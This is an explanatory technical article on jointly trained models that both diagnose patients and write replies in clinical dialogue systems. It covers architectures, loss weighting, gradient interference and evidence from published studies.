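# One model that diagnoses and replies: risks of joint classification and response generation in clinical dialogue systems

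## What a joint model is and how it produces a diagnosis and a reply

A clinical dialogue system is a program that converses with patients about their health, mostly by text. It takes a history, suggests what may be wrong, or advises on what to do next. Some of these programs use one neural network both to classify the patient's condition and to write the next message to the patient. A network that does both with shared parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) is a joint model.

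In an invented example, a 34-year-old woman writes that she has had a cough for two weeks and that since yesterday her right side has hurt when she breathes in. When the system asks about fever, she says her temperature was 38.6 °C this morning. A joint model then produces two outputs. One is a list of probabilities: pneumonia 0.68, bronchitis 0.17, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) 0.08, anything else 0.07. The other is a message to her: "Thank you. Are you short of breath, and is either of your legs swollen or sore?" A clinic might use the probabilities to decide how soon a doctor calls her back, but she sees only the message. Doctors ask about swollen legs when they suspect a clot, yet the listed probability of a clot is only 8 percent. Whether the probabilities influenced the question depends on how engineers connected the two outputs, which they can do in at least three ways.

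*Medical Dialogue*, a survey by Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), divides medical dialogue systems that generate text into pipelines and end-to-end models. In a pipeline, one component extracts symptoms and intentions from the patient's message, another picks the next action, and a third puts that action into words. An end-to-end model generates the reply directly from the conversation so far, with no supervised step in between. A joint model also generates the reply directly from the conversation, but adds diagnosis as a supervised step.

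### Tokens, encoders, decoders and heads

Before a language model can process a message, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Cough" may be one token and "38.6" may be three. The encoder turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and recomputes the vectors layer by layer so that each one reflects the tokens around it. It does this through attention, which takes a weighted average of the vectors of other tokens, using weights that the network computes from the vectors themselves. By the last layer, the vector for "side" in the woman's message differs from the vector for "side" in "side effect" because the encoder has mixed in information from "hurts" and "breathes".

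The decoder writes text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks the most likely one (or draws one at random according to the probabilities), appends it to the text and repeats. Cross-attention links the decoder to the encoder. At each step the decoder computes a weight for each of the encoder's vectors and adds up the weighted vectors, so when it writes "breath" it can draw heavily on "hurts" and very little on "this morning".

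Sha, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for medical large language models*, sort current networks into encoder-only models such as BERT, which suit classification and extraction, encoder-decoder models such as BART and T5, and decoder-only models such as GPT and Llama. A decoder-only model treats the conversation and the reply as one continuous text. Its attention lets each token's vector draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, whereas in an encoder every token can draw on every other.

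A classification head is a small layer at the end of the network. It takes one vector that represents the whole conversation, multiplies it by a table of learned weights with one row per condition, and rescales the results into positive numbers that add up to 1, which are the probabilities in the woman's list. The language head, which produces the next-token probabilities, does the same calculation with one row for every token in the vocabulary.

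Training measures the network's error with a single number called the loss, which is large when the network gave the right answer a low probability and near zero when it gave it a high one. After each batch of examples, the training program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. A joint model has two losses, one for the label and one for the reply, and training uses both to adjust the same parameters.

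### A classification head on the encoder

The most direct way to build a joint model is to run the conversation through an encoder once and give the resulting vectors to both a classification head and a decoder. The classification head uses them to predict a diagnosis, and the decoder uses them, through cross-attention, to generate a reply.

*Terminology-aware Medical Dialogue Generation* (2022) uses this design. Its model builds on BART, an encoder-decoder model from 2019. A classifier on top of the encoder's vectors marks which tokens relate to medical terminology, and the decoder learns to reproduce real doctors' replies. The classifier is a training aid that helps the decoder by making the encoder's vectors carry more information about medical terms. To produce a diagnosis instead, an engineer would replace the term classifier with a head that has one row per condition and leave the rest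 of the model unchanged.

In this design the reply cannot depend on the label. Write x for the conversation so far, c for the label and y for the reply. The network computes

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x)

which means that once the conversation is fixed, the choice of label has no bearing on the choice of words. Suppose a doctor looks at the woman's list and changes "pneumonia" to "pulmonary embolism". The message on her screen stays the same, because no connection runs from the head to the decoder. The two outputs may still fit together, since they start from the same vectors, and in easy cases they probably will. But any agreement comes from what training happened to store in those vectors.

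### The label as the first token of the output

Engineers can create the missing connection without adding a new part to the model. They give each condition its own label token and train the decoder to write that token before the reply. For the woman, the decoder would write the token for pneumonia and then the message, and the software would remove the token before showing her the message. The diagnosis is now generated as text, and the decoder's probabilities for the label tokens at the first position can serve as the list.

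Because a decoder always takes its own earlier tokens as input, the reply can now depend on the label:

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) used a joint model for conversations with distressed people. The model generated a strategy token before each message, labelling it with one of eight support strategies, such as asking a question or reflecting feelings. The researchers gathered their data in the same order, requiring the crowdworkers who played the supporter to choose a strategy before typing.

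The closest clinical example comes from *D4* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2022), a Chinese dataset of consultations about depression, which were simulated because real ones are private. The researchers first collected 478 "portraits", short records of symptoms that volunteers gave to a questionnaire chatbot; 68 of these volunteers reported a clinical diagnosis of depression. Crowdworkers with some training then acted out consultations from the portraits, as patient or doctor. Psychiatrists and psychotherapists supervised them and wrote a diagnosis and symptom summary for each dialogue. Of more than 4,400 dialogues, 1,339 passed the quality checks. The crowdworkers playing doctors also tagged their own messages by topic, such as mood, sleep, appetite, suicidal tendency or empathy.

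Yao and colleagues made the topic the first token of the reply and trained topic and reply together. They used BLEU-2, which scores overlap in single words and word pairs, to measure how closely the generated replies matched those of the acting doctors. A BART model with no topic token scored 19.3 percent. The score was 28.6 percent when the model generated its own topic first, and 37.0 percent when Yao and colleagues supplied the correct topic. The wording of the reply therefore depends on the topic, and a wrong topic makes the reply match the doctors' less closely. The model's own topic was right about 60 percent of the time, and it did worst on empathy, which made up nearly a quarter of what the acting doctors said. Topics from a separate BERT classifier raised the score to 33.7 percent. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the better topics, but topic accuracy rose by less than two points,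 which seems small for a five-point gain in BLEU-2.

One of their sample dialogues shows the stakes more clearly than the scores do. The patient mentions an earlier suicide attempt and has not told their parents. The person acting as the doctor replies with a message, tagged as empathy, that asks the patient to turn to a professional if the thoughts return. The BART model instead picked the tag for core symptoms and wrote a routine question about how the patient had been feeling lately. Supplying the correct tag helped BART, which then advised seeing a doctor as soon as possible, but it did not guarantee a suitable reply. Given the same tag, CPT, a Chinese model that scored slightly higher than BART, wrote a garbled sentence that can be read as proposing that the two of them try self-harm.

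During training, the decoder receives the correct label as its first token, even if it would have generated a different one (this is called teacher forcing). In use, it receives the label it generated. If it wrongly generates "bronchitis" for the woman with the sore side, it has to continue from a wrong label, which it never did in training, and it may write a fluent, reassuring message about bronchitis. The formula also allows the reply to depend on the label without requiring it to. If most replies in the training data are general questions such as "How long have you had this?", a decoder can reach a low loss while giving the label token almost no weight.

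The D4 system jointly models the reply and its topic, which is what the doctor is about to talk about rather than a diagnosis. Yao and colleagues predicted the severity of depression and the risk of suicide as separate tasks, from either the dialogue or a summary of the symptoms. The best model did poorly at sorting patients into four levels of severity from the dialogue alone, with an F1 score of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. The best score from the symptom summaries was 0.72. Most of the patient actors had no depression, and Yao and colleagues warn that the actors' wording is not a sufficient basis for classifying the illness. The D4 results therefore support the claim that a label placed before the reply steers it, but Yao and colleagues did not test a network that states a depression diagnosis and then uses it to reply to the patient.

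### One decoder with two heads

Large models such as Llama are decoder-only, so they have no encoder to attach a classification head to. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last input token is the only one whose vector can draw on the entire conversation. Developers therefore usually attach the classification head to that vector. The language head then generates the reply, starting from the same position.

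Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CLSGen*, built a joint model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It differs from a clinical joint model because it writes an explanation instead of a reply to a patient. In its main task, the input is a hospital discharge note and the label is whether the patient died within 30 or 90 days. The classification head, which has two small layers, takes the vector of the last input token and outputs a probability. The language head writes the explanation, followed by a label in words, such as "1:death".

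The dataset had labels but no explanations, a common problem when training a model to produce both. Yoon and colleagues used a second language model to generate the explanations. For each note, it made up to five attempts at a rationale and a verdict, and they kept the first well-formed attempt whose verdict matched the known outcome. If all five failed, they dropped the note. This procedure ensures that the training texts agree with the training labels. It also tends to exclude patients who died without any warning in their notes, and deaths were already rare in the dataset.

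This arrangement produces two diagnoses for one patient, a probability from the head and a label in the text. The probability never enters the token sequence, so the decoder would write the same text without the head. The written label comes after the rationale and depends on it, which reverses the order in D4. To make the reply follow from the head's diagnosis, an engineer has to convert the most probable label into words and add it to the input before the decoder starts. The model then behaves much like one that writes its label first, except that the label comes from a head that engineers can tune and test as a classifier.

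### The joint loss

All three designs minimise the same kind of sum:

L = L_gen + λ · L_cls

Ide and Kawahara (2021), in *Multi-Task Learning of Generation and Classification for Emotion-Aware Dialogue Response Generation*, give the two terms in their standard form. The classification loss is

L_cls = −log p(c | x)

where c is the correct label. If the woman does have pneumonia, the loss is −log 0.68, or about 0.39. If she has a clot, it is −log 0.08, or about 2.5. The generation loss adds up the same quantity over the N tokens of the reference reply, meaning the one that the human doctor wrote:

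L_gen = −Σ log p(y_j | x, y_1, …, y_{j−1}), for j from 1 to N

The factor λ sets the weight of the diagnosis loss, L_cls. When the label is the first token, L_cls is the first term of the sum over tokens, and λ is 1 unless someone changes it. Yoon and colleagues also add their two losses without a weight.

Even when λ is 1, the two jobs can contribute very different amounts to the total loss. Suppose the doctor's reply has 18 tokens and the network gave each a probability of 0.3. The generation loss, summed over tokens, is then about 21.7, and the badly wrong diagnosis of a clot supplies only a tenth of the total. Many training programs average over tokens instead, which lowers the generation loss to 1.2 and raises the diagnosis's share to two thirds. Values of λ from different projects are therefore comparable only if the projects all sum or all average over tokens.

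Ide and Kawahara's system, which handles everyday conversation rather than medical dialogue, is a single BART model with a language head and up to three classification heads. One classifies text into six emotions, another into twelve, and the third as positive or negative. To classify a sentence, the system feeds it to both the encoder and the decoder and takes the output of a classification head. To reply, it runs the network again with the language head, and the reply does not depend on the predicted emotion.

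A dialogue corpus supplied 76,052 pairs of utterance and reply, and sources such as tweets and film reviews supplied about 16,000 examples for each emotion task. The dialogue corpus also had emotion labels, but Ide and Kawahara did not use them because nearly all were "other". No training example had both a reply and a label, so each batch trained a single task. The sum L therefore describes the average over many batches rather than any one step. How often each task comes up also weights it implicitly, in addition to λ.

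The researchers worried that classification would dominate training, because it needs fewer passes through the data than reply generation. They fixed the weight of the reply task at 1 and tried weights between 0 and 1 for the emotion tasks. Crowdworkers then rated 100 replies per model on a five-point scale. For attention to the speaker's emotion, the model trained on replies alone scored 3.44. Adding the six-emotion task at full weight raised the score to 3.59, and giving the six-emotion and positive-negative tasks a weight of one half each raised it to 4.00. Replacing the positive-negative task with the twelve-emotion task, at the same weights, lowered the score to 3.37, below that of the model trained on replies alone. With 100 replies per model and no error margins, gaps of a tenth of a point mean little. The difference between 3.37 and 4.00, which came from swapping one auxiliary task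 for another, is harder to dismiss.

The joint models recognised the six emotions with 63 to 66 percent accuracy, but Ide and Kawahara trained no emotion-only model for comparison, because better classification was not their aim. The experiment therefore tests whether adding a classification task improves replies, but not whether learning to reply improves classification. The second question is at least as important for a clinical system.

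### Telling one network from two

Descriptions of clinical systems often leave it unclear whether the system uses a joint model. "A virtual agent that detects depression and responds to it" could be one network or several. In practice, a model is joint if training on the diagnosis changes the parameters that generate the reply.

*We Care* (Moon and Bhattacharyya, 2024) has a separated design, with no parameters shared between its detection and reply networks, although its abstract introduces one virtual agent with two core functions. The detector is the encoder of a video and audio transformer with a classification head, trained on 1,261 YouTube vlogs, about half of them by people with depression. The replies come from Mistral-7B, an open language model, fine-tuned on therapy conversations. The input to the reply stage is the text of what the person said. A Mistral model first identifies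 a type of distorted thinking in that text, and this type then guides the reply. *Medical Dialogue Generation via Intuitive-then-Analytical Differential Diagnosis* (2024) also has a separated design, which uses BERT-type encoders to diagnose and a separate BART model to write the reply.

Designers can choose separately whether diagnosis and reply share parameters and whether the reply depends on the diagnostic label. With a classification head on the encoder, the two tasks share nearly all their parameters, but the reply has no access to the label. If two separate networks are used instead, the reply can still follow the label closely when the software passes it to the reply network as text.

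### Why builders combine the two jobs

The most concrete reason to train one model for both tasks is that diagnostic labels are scarce. Every recorded consultation already contains the doctor's replies, but labeling one with a diagnosis takes an expert's time. In Yao and colleagues' comparison of datasets, MedDialog, a collection of medical conversations, has about 3.4 million dialogues. D4 has 1,339 with a psychiatrist's diagnosis, and DAIC-WOZ, a set of interviews about psychological distress, has 189. In a joint model, training on replies helps to shape the vectors that the diagnosis head uses, so the head should need fewer labels.

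That reasoning depends on the plentiful text resembling the scarce text. In the D4 experiments, a model trained on MedDialog did far worse at writing replies than a BART model trained on general Chinese text (13.4 against 28.6 percent on BLEU-2). Yao and colleagues attribute this partly to the larger scale of the general models and partly to the differences between conversations about depression and those about physical illness.

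Cost is another reason. Ide and Kawahara point out that earlier emotion-aware systems needed separate units or a special architecture, while theirs needs no extra unit. The saving can be large because a head is tiny compared with the network beneath it. In *CLSGen*, the head adds about 8 million weights to a network of 8 billion, or about 0.1%. A hospital would host one model and process each conversation once. Yuan and Sun make a similar case for a multi-task encoder-decoder in *MEDI-BERPT*, a Stanford student project on Chinese healthcare. They contrast it with earlier models that could only classify or only produce doctor-like answers.

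Joint training may also let each task inform the other. To ask the woman about her legs, a network needs some internal representation of a possible clot, and the diagnosis head needs the same representation. Hossain, Alexandersson and Müller (2024) relied on a similar argument in *M3TCM*, which handles two classification tasks for counselling sessions but doesn't generate replies. One attention layer processes both the client's and the therapist's utterances, and a separate head labels each, so what the layer learns about one speaker is available for the other. But two tasks can also pull the shared parameters in different directions, and the resulting loss of performance is called interference or negative transfer. Yoon and colleagues found an extreme case, in which training on classification alone destroyed the model's ability to write.

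### Encoder-decoders and single text streams in 2026

Much of the research on joint models uses BART and related encoder-decoder models, but Sha and colleagues describe decoder-only models as the dominant architecture. In their table of representative models, the newest encoder-decoder dates from 2022, while the newest decoder-only model dates from 2026. The largest decoder-only model listed has 744 billion parameters, compared with 140 or 400 million for BART. Encoder-decoders are still widely used in medicine for turning one text faithfully into another, as in clinical reports, summaries and translation. Biomedical versions such as BioBART and SciFive are still common starting points, and a hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers may have good reason to choose an encoder-decoder. For open conversation with patients, people now mostly build on large decoder-only models.

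Many of these models have no classification head, and the same language head writes both the diagnosis and the reply as text. For example, *AIPatient Arena* (2026), a test of language models in simulated consultations, prompts the model to play a doctor with at most 15 turns. Each turn must be either a question for the patient or a final answer with a diagnosis, the reasoning behind it and a list of drugs. The turns with questions include no diagnosis output. If the woman with the sore side were the patient, an observer would have to guess from the question about her legs which conditions were under consideration, and no probability would be on record until the end. *MIND* (2026) also treats inquiry and diagnosis as one task, for psychiatric consultations, and trains the model by reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards.

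When a model writes the diagnosis and the reply in a single text stream, their order determines whether the reply can depend on the diagnosis. If the diagnosis comes first, even in hidden notes, it becomes part of the input for everything the model writes next. A diagnosis written after the reply cannot influence it, and may instead be based on what the reply said.

Larger systems produce the diagnosis and the reply over several calls to the model. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin et al., 2025) describes a version of AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversation, that works this way. Its dialogue agent, a fine-tuned Gemini model, uses three calls for each message to the patient, one to plan it, one to draft it and one to revise it. A background routine keeps a file on the patient with a summary, a list of the most plausible diagnoses and a care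 plan that a second agent writes. Every step of the reply takes this file as input, so the reply can depend on the diagnosis. But the routine updates the file periodically, not after every message. If a patient mentions a swollen leg, the next reply may therefore take it into account before the routine has updated the diagnoses.

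## What training both tasks together gains and costs

Positive transfer occurs when training on one task improves a network's performance on another. To test for it directly, researchers can train the same network twice on the same conversations, once with both losses and once with only one, and compare the results on the same test. Few medical studies do this. They usually also change something else, such as the starting network or the amount of data, so the reader has to work out how much of the gain is due to joint training.

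### Does learning to reply improve classification?

The Stanford student project by Yuan and Sun comes closest to a clinical joint model, though it predicts a medical department rather than a diagnosis. It uses MedDialog conversations from the ten most common departments, about 598,000 for training and 75,000 for testing. Each example contains a patient's description of the problem, the department of the doctor who answered, and that doctor's first reply. A BERT encoder with a classification head predicts the department, and a GPT-2 decoder, linked to the encoder by cross-attention, learns to write the reply. Both losses update the encoder during training.

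The joint model picked the right department 91 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for a plain BERT classifier. But the joint model used a different encoder, medBERT, which was pretrained on Chinese medical text. A medBERT classifier without the decoder reached 87 percent, so three of the seven points came from the encoder and at most four from learning to reply. The joint model's F1 was three points higher than medBERT's, at 0.86 compared with 0.83. With 75,000 test examples, differences of this size are not due to which patients were in the test. However, Yuan and Sun give only one result per model, so it is unclear how much the accuracy would change if they retrained the same model.

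Learning to generate replies probably helps the classifier during training, because the doctor whose department serves as the label also wrote the reply. A dermatologist's reply is full of dermatology, so an encoder that learns to support it gets a second, more detailed version of the label. The paper suggests that the generated replies help because they contain words like "skin" or "bone", but they can't help directly, since the classification head takes its vectors from the encoder before the decoder has written anything. Training on replies should also help with diagnoses, because a doctor who suspects pneumonia writes about X-rays and antibiotics. But the replies only help if they are informative, and many in this dataset opened by thanking the patient and asking for a photo.

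In *Multi-Task Learning for Depression Detection in Dialogs*, Li, Braud and Amblard (2022) found a much larger gain. They trained a small recurrent network, which processes text one step at a time, to detect depression in the DAIC-WOZ interviews. Trained on that task alone, it had an F1 score of 43.9 percent. Training it to also classify emotion, topic and dialogue act (what an utterance does, such as asking a question) raised the score to 70.6 percent. The network does not generate replies, so the result concerns joint training in general.

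The comparison also mixes joint training with extra data. The labels for the added tasks came from DailyDialog, a collection of 13,118 everyday conversations for learners of English, while the depression task had 107 training interviews. The network learned its word vectors from scratch, so without DailyDialog it had only those 107 interviews to learn English from. Some of the gain may come from the extra English text rather than the added tasks. Pretraining the depression-only network on the same conversations without their labels would have shown how much, but Li and colleagues report no such test. The test set is also small. Of its 47 interviews, the network trained on depression alone classified 30 correctly and the joint one 35, while giving everyone the more common label would get 33 right.

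Results on the added tasks were mixed. Compared with networks trained on each task alone, the joint network did slightly better on emotion (40.0 against 38.3) and slightly worse on dialogue acts (67.8 against 68.8) and topics (52.0 against 52.4). Li and colleagues consider this comparison unfair because they had tuned the joint network for depression. Similarly, a clinical joint model tuned for its diagnoses is not tuned for its replies.

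### Does learning to classify improve the replies?

*Terminology-aware Medical Dialogue Generation* comes closer to isolating the effect, because it compares the same BART model on the same data with and without the term classifier's loss. With the loss, BLEU-4, which scores overlap with the doctor's reply in sequences of up to four words, rose from 0.036 to 0.042, and the replies became more varied. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, which measure shared words and word pairs, fell by 5 or 6 percent. The researchers describe gains on all metrics, but their results table shows these two declines. The classifier's task is also unusually easy, because the input already has a marker before each medical term, and spotting terms is very different from making a diagnosis.

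The other evidence is mixed as well. In Ide and Kawahara's study, training on emotion tasks raised or lowered the ratings of replies, depending on the combination of tasks. Yuan and Sun found the joint model's replies less coherent than those of GPT-2 alone, but more relevant to the patient's condition. They based this on reading samples, and left the BLEU scores out of their paper because both models scored low.

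A diagnosis can also improve replies when the two tasks share no parameters. *Medical Dialogue Generation via Intuitive-then-Analytical Differential Diagnosis*, which uses separate networks, reports BLEU-1 scores 0.61 and 0.78 points above the best earlier system on two Chinese datasets. Its system differs from the earlier ones in many ways, so the diagnosis may not account for the whole gain.

### How the larger loss can crowd out the smaller

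In one common form of interference, as *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) describes it, one task's gradient dominates the shared update and the other tasks stagnate or regress, until the joint model does worse than separate models would. (A gradient lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters a small step the opposite way.)

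The choice between summing and averaging the reply's token losses can cause this by itself. With a 40-token reply at an average loss of 2.0 per token and a diagnosis label loss of 0.5, the label makes up 0.6 percent of the total loss if token losses are summed and 20 percent if they are averaged. To give the two tasks equal shares, a developer would need to set λ, the weight on the diagnosis loss, to 160 with summed losses and 4 with averaged ones. With summed losses, the balance also depends on reply length. At 10 tokens per reply, the label's share is 2.4 percent, so a λ that suits one clinic's short replies may not suit another's long ones.

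A task's share of the loss is only a rough guide to its share of the update, because a large loss can have a small gradient. In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained one small transformer, with a few million parameters, on two artificial tasks and measured the gradient from each. One task was to answer a question about a 5-by-5 grid of colours in a single token, and the other was to write out a grid from a description, which takes 26 tokens. By the end of training, the writing gradient was only about a fortieth the size of the answering gradient. When the researchers scaled the writing gradient down to compensate for its larger number of tokens, writing accuracy fell from 99.8 to 60.7 percent on average, and answering did not improve. Correcting for token counts without checking the gradients can therefore further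 reduce the influence of the task that already has the smaller gradient.

### When the gradients point in opposite directions

Two tasks can also interfere when their gradients are of similar size. Imagine a network with just two shared parameters and these gradients for classification and generation:

g_cls = (1, 0) and g_gen = (−2, 1)

Classification calls for lowering the first parameter, while generation calls for raising it. The gradients add up to (−1, 1), so with step size η the parameters change by η · (1, −1). For a small step, the change in each loss is the dot product of its gradient and the change in the parameters:

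classification: (1, 0) · (1, −1) · η = +η

generation: (−2, 1) · (1, −1) · η = −3η

The total loss falls by 2η even though the diagnosis gets worse. Researchers call two gradients conflicting when their dot product is negative, as it is here (−2).

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced a repair called PCGrad. If two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the part that points against the other:

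g_cls′ = (1, 0) + (2/5) · (−2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4)

g_gen′ = (−2, 1) + 2 · (1, 0) = (0, 1)

The factors 2/5 and 2 are each the size of the dot product divided by the squared length of the other task's gradient. The repaired gradients add up to (0.2, 1.4). A step against this sum lowers the classification loss by 0.2η and the generation loss by η, so both tasks improve, though generation improves only a third as much as before.

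A fixed weight could have produced much the same update. PCGrad's vector (0.2, 1.4) equals 3 · g_cls + 1.4 · g_gen, which has the same direction as an ordinary weighted sum with λ at about 2.1. In this example, any λ between 2 and 2.5 lowers both losses. With two tasks, PCGrad in effect chooses new weights at every step, whereas λ usually stays the same throughout training.

It is less clear how often such conflicts arise in medical models and whether they matter. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation*, studied networks that write reports on chest X-rays while also training on clinical tasks such as disease classification. These networks closely resemble a joint model, but they produce a report instead of a reply. The gradients from report writing and from the clinical tasks conflicted 53.8 percent of the time. The researchers take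 this as confirmation of an intrinsic conflict, but it is weak evidence that the tasks work against each other, because two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions would also conflict about half the time.

In the grid experiments, Jiang and colleagues removed the conflict between the tasks' gradients. The average of the two accuracies changed by 0.002, while runs that differed only in their random seed varied by 0.037. The amount of conflict during training also predicted the final accuracies poorly across 63 combinations of method, data mix and seed. However, the gradients were almost at right angles from the start, so there was very little conflict to remove. The experiment is evidence against treating gradient conflict as a general measure of interference, but we can infer little from it about networks in which the tasks strongly oppose each other.

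### A language model that lost its language

A language model trained on classification alone can lose its ability to write coherent text, because no competing loss preserves it. Before building their joint model, Yoon and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way. As training went on, they prompted it to answer in a fixed format and counted how many answers a program could parse. After the 11th epoch (pass through the training data), the program could parse almost none. Samples from the 13th epoch consist of meaningless fragments such as "Pom Pomuppy Pom Pom".

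Training on classification alone changes the heads' shared vectors to separate the classes, and nothing in the loss keeps those vectors usable by the language head. The model can then get worse at generating text, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Yoon and colleagues also compared the label the model wrote with the one from its classification head, and agreement fell from the start of training, well before the text became gibberish. Part of that fall may have occurred because the head was learning from patients' outcomes while the written label had no such training, so the two could disagree more often even if the writing stayed as good as before. Whatever the cause, the mismatch matters for patients, because staff would quickly notice nonsense but could easily miss a fluent message that no longer matches the model's classification.

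Adding the generation loss prevented the collapse. Between 97.6 and 100 percent of the joint model's outputs on the three test sets could be parsed. Yoon and colleagues compared the joint model with prompted Llama models and a small convolutional network, but not with a Llama trained only to classify, so the effect of the added loss on classification is unknown.

### Three labels at once

*Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning* (Bhat, Dehkharghani and Erdem, 2026) did include single-task training. It used 4,243 Reddit posts and the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The main task was to sort each post into anxiety, bipolar disorder, depression or SuicideWatch (a forum for people with suicidal thoughts). The other two were to list which of eight emotions the post contained and to label its sentiment positive or negative. Although the model writes its labels as text, all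 three are classification tasks, so the experiment does not test whether diagnosis interferes with replying. The scores are micro-F1 on 425 test posts. For the mental health and sentiment tasks, micro-F1 is the share of correct labels.

| Training | Mental health problem | Emotions | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.619 | 0.293 | 0.565 |
| One task only | 0.739 | 0.600 | not tested |
| Mental health, then emotions, then sentiment | 0.762 | 0.439 | 0.864 |
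| Emotions, then mental health, then sentiment | 0.626 | 0.605 | 0.946 |
| All three together | 0.195 | 0.545 | 0.774 |

The jointly trained model did very poorly on the main task. It labelled about 390 of the 425 posts as anxiety and recognised none of the 92 from SuicideWatch. Labelling every post as depression would have scored 0.384, nearly twice the model's score. Bhat and colleagues attribute the poor result to negative transfer, in which the emotion and sentiment gradients overwhelmed the main task. However, they did not measure the gradients, and they trained each model only once.

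The output format is a simpler explanation. The joint version used one prompt for all three tasks, and the model had to write its answers in a set layout. Before any training, switching to this prompt cut the main task's score from 0.619 to 0.009 because the model rarely followed the layout. Training fixed most of the formatting, but some outputs still had missing or invalid labels. The joint model also learned the emotion task reasonably well, which is evidence against a general failure of joint training. A better test would mix the three tasks in training but give each its own prompt. So far, the score of 0.195 shows that one way of combining tasks can fail badly, and that a developer who looks only at the average over tasks could miss the failure.

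About 94 percent of the test posts are negative, so a program that always answers "negative" scores 0.939 on sentiment. Only the sequence that began with emotions beat that, by three posts.

### One checkpoint for two tasks

During training, developers regularly save copies of the network, called checkpoints, and later choose one to use. A joint model has to use the same checkpoint for both tasks, but the best checkpoint for one task may not be the best for the other.

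Ali, Basir and colleagues (2026), in *HUMAID-NER*, tracked two jointly trained tasks epoch by epoch on tweets about disasters. Their BERT network sorted each tweet into one of ten humanitarian categories and marked words that named things such as places, casualties and supplies. Marking words gives the network many training signals per tweet, as writing a reply would, while classification gives it one. Classification peaked at epoch 3, with an F1 score of 0.748, and slipped to 0.734 by epoch 15, while the score for marking words climbed from 0.711 to 0.873. The average of the two was highest at epoch 12, so choosing the model with the best average meant accepting a classification score of 0.736, just over one point below its peak.

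Both training losses kept falling to the end, so they did not reveal the decline in classification. Ali and colleagues attribute the decline to interference, noting that each tweet can produce up to 2,688 signals for marking words and only one for classification. But their loss averages over the tokens, which removes much of that imbalance, and classifiers often start to overfit after a few epochs even when trained alone. Without a classification-only run for comparison, the cause is uncertain, though choosing a checkpoint is equally difficult whether it is interference or overfitting.

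Developers choose which checkpoint to keep in different ways, often without much discussion. *Terminology-aware Medical Dialogue Generation* keeps the one that best predicts the doctors' replies. Li and colleagues chose by the depression score. Yoon and colleagues added up three standardised scores, one for classification and two for agreement between the head and the written label, and so chose epoch 5 of 20 for the hospital notes. None of the three scores measures the quality of the explanation. Developers who pick the checkpoint with the lowest total loss on held-out data may be choosing almost entirely by the replies, because the label makes up only 0.6 percent of the summed loss in the 40-token example. Saving one checkpoint for diagnosis and another for replies would avoid the compromise, but the hospital would then have to run two networks.

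### Weights, projection, adapters and task order

The simplest remedy for interference is to adjust λ. A developer trains the model several times with different values, then compares diagnosis and replies separately on held-out conversations. More elaborate methods set the weights automatically or, like PCGrad, change the gradients themselves, but they often do no better than a plain sum of the losses. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that a plain sum, combined with standard techniques against overfitting, matched or beat complex optimisers in widely used tests. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) reached a similar conclusion for language and vision tasks, as long as the weights were suitable, and reported that results depend heavily on training settings such as the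 learning rate.

The radiology experiments fit this pattern. On the strongest report-writing system Zhang and colleagues tested, a plain weighted sum scored 0.607 for clinical accuracy, measured by a program that extracts 14 kinds of finding from the reports. Six published optimisers scored between 0.604 and 0.618, while a seventh fell to 0.076 and could no longer write reports. Zhang and colleagues' own method reached 0.626, and it also improved the average clinical accuracy of all eight systems. But they tuned their method for each system and ran the competing optimisers at default settings, so tuning may account for some of its lead. In the grid experiments, the plain sum averaged 0.814 over the two tasks and a method in the style of PCGrad averaged 0.820. This gap is smaller than the variation between random seeds.

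However, tuning λ may not always be enough. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) uses a theoretical argument to identify a failure mode of weighted sums, which it calls "gradient disagreement". None of the medical experiments above tests for it. If every value of λ leaves either the diagnosis or the replies unacceptable, a more elaborate method is worth trying.

Learned weights can also end up where they started. Ali and colleagues used uncertainty weighting, which gives each task t an adjustable number s_t and minimises

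L = ½ · Σ (e^(−s_t) · L_t + s_t)

A larger s_t reduces that task's weight, and the added s_t keeps training from shrinking a difficult task's weight to nothing. Both s_t values started at 0 and finished at about 1.26, so the tasks ended training with almost equal weights. Unsurprisingly, the average score stayed at 0.806, the same as with fixed weights.

Gradient projection also takes a lot of memory. PCGrad needs a separate gradient for each task, and for a model with 8 billion parameters, each gradient takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) calls this impractical for large language models and resolves conflicts one block of parameters at a time. According to *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), the convergence proof for PCGrad covers only two tasks with convex (bowl-shaped) losses.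 A joint model has two tasks, but the proof doesn't apply to it because the losses of deep networks are not convex.

Adapters remove most of the memory problem. An adapter is a small set of new weights that developers train while leaving the original network unchanged. Both Yoon and colleagues and Bhat and colleagues used the most common kind, LoRA, which represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin ones. For a 4,096-by-4,096 table in Llama, Yoon and colleagues' adapter has 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million, so storing a separate gradient for each task takes little memory. The two tasks can still interfere if they share an adapter. Giving each task its own adapter on a frozen network prevents that, but it also prevents training on one task from improving the other.

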